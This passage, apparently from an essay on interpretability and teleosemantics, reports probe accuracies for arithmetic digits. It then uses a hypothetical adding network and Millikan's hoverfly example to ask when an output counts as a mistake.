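| Training | Last digit of the first number | Last digit of the second number | Last digit of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.0% | 98.1% | 12.7% |
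| With extra help in representing numbers | 99.6% | 99.8% | 84.8% |

The extra help made the last digit of the sum much easier to find, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. So a network can contain information useful for addition without having a reliable procedure for adding. A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Showing that would require an intervention like the one on Othello-GPT.

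Inspection can't replace the history, because a description of a machine's parts does not by itself determine which of its outputs are faults. Suppose engineers train a network on sums of numbers below 57. They find that it has an adding mechanism and a separate part that replaces the answer with 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. They can predict that it will answer 5 to 68 + 57, but they can't yet say whether that answer is a mistake.

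During training, the separate part never affected an answer, so it never helped the network score well. The adding mechanism did help, and it would have given 125 if the separate part had not overridden it. Millikan can therefore call 5 a mistake with more confidence than she can say that a hoverfly with a blind spot should have turned, because the fly has no mechanism that responds at 505° per second.
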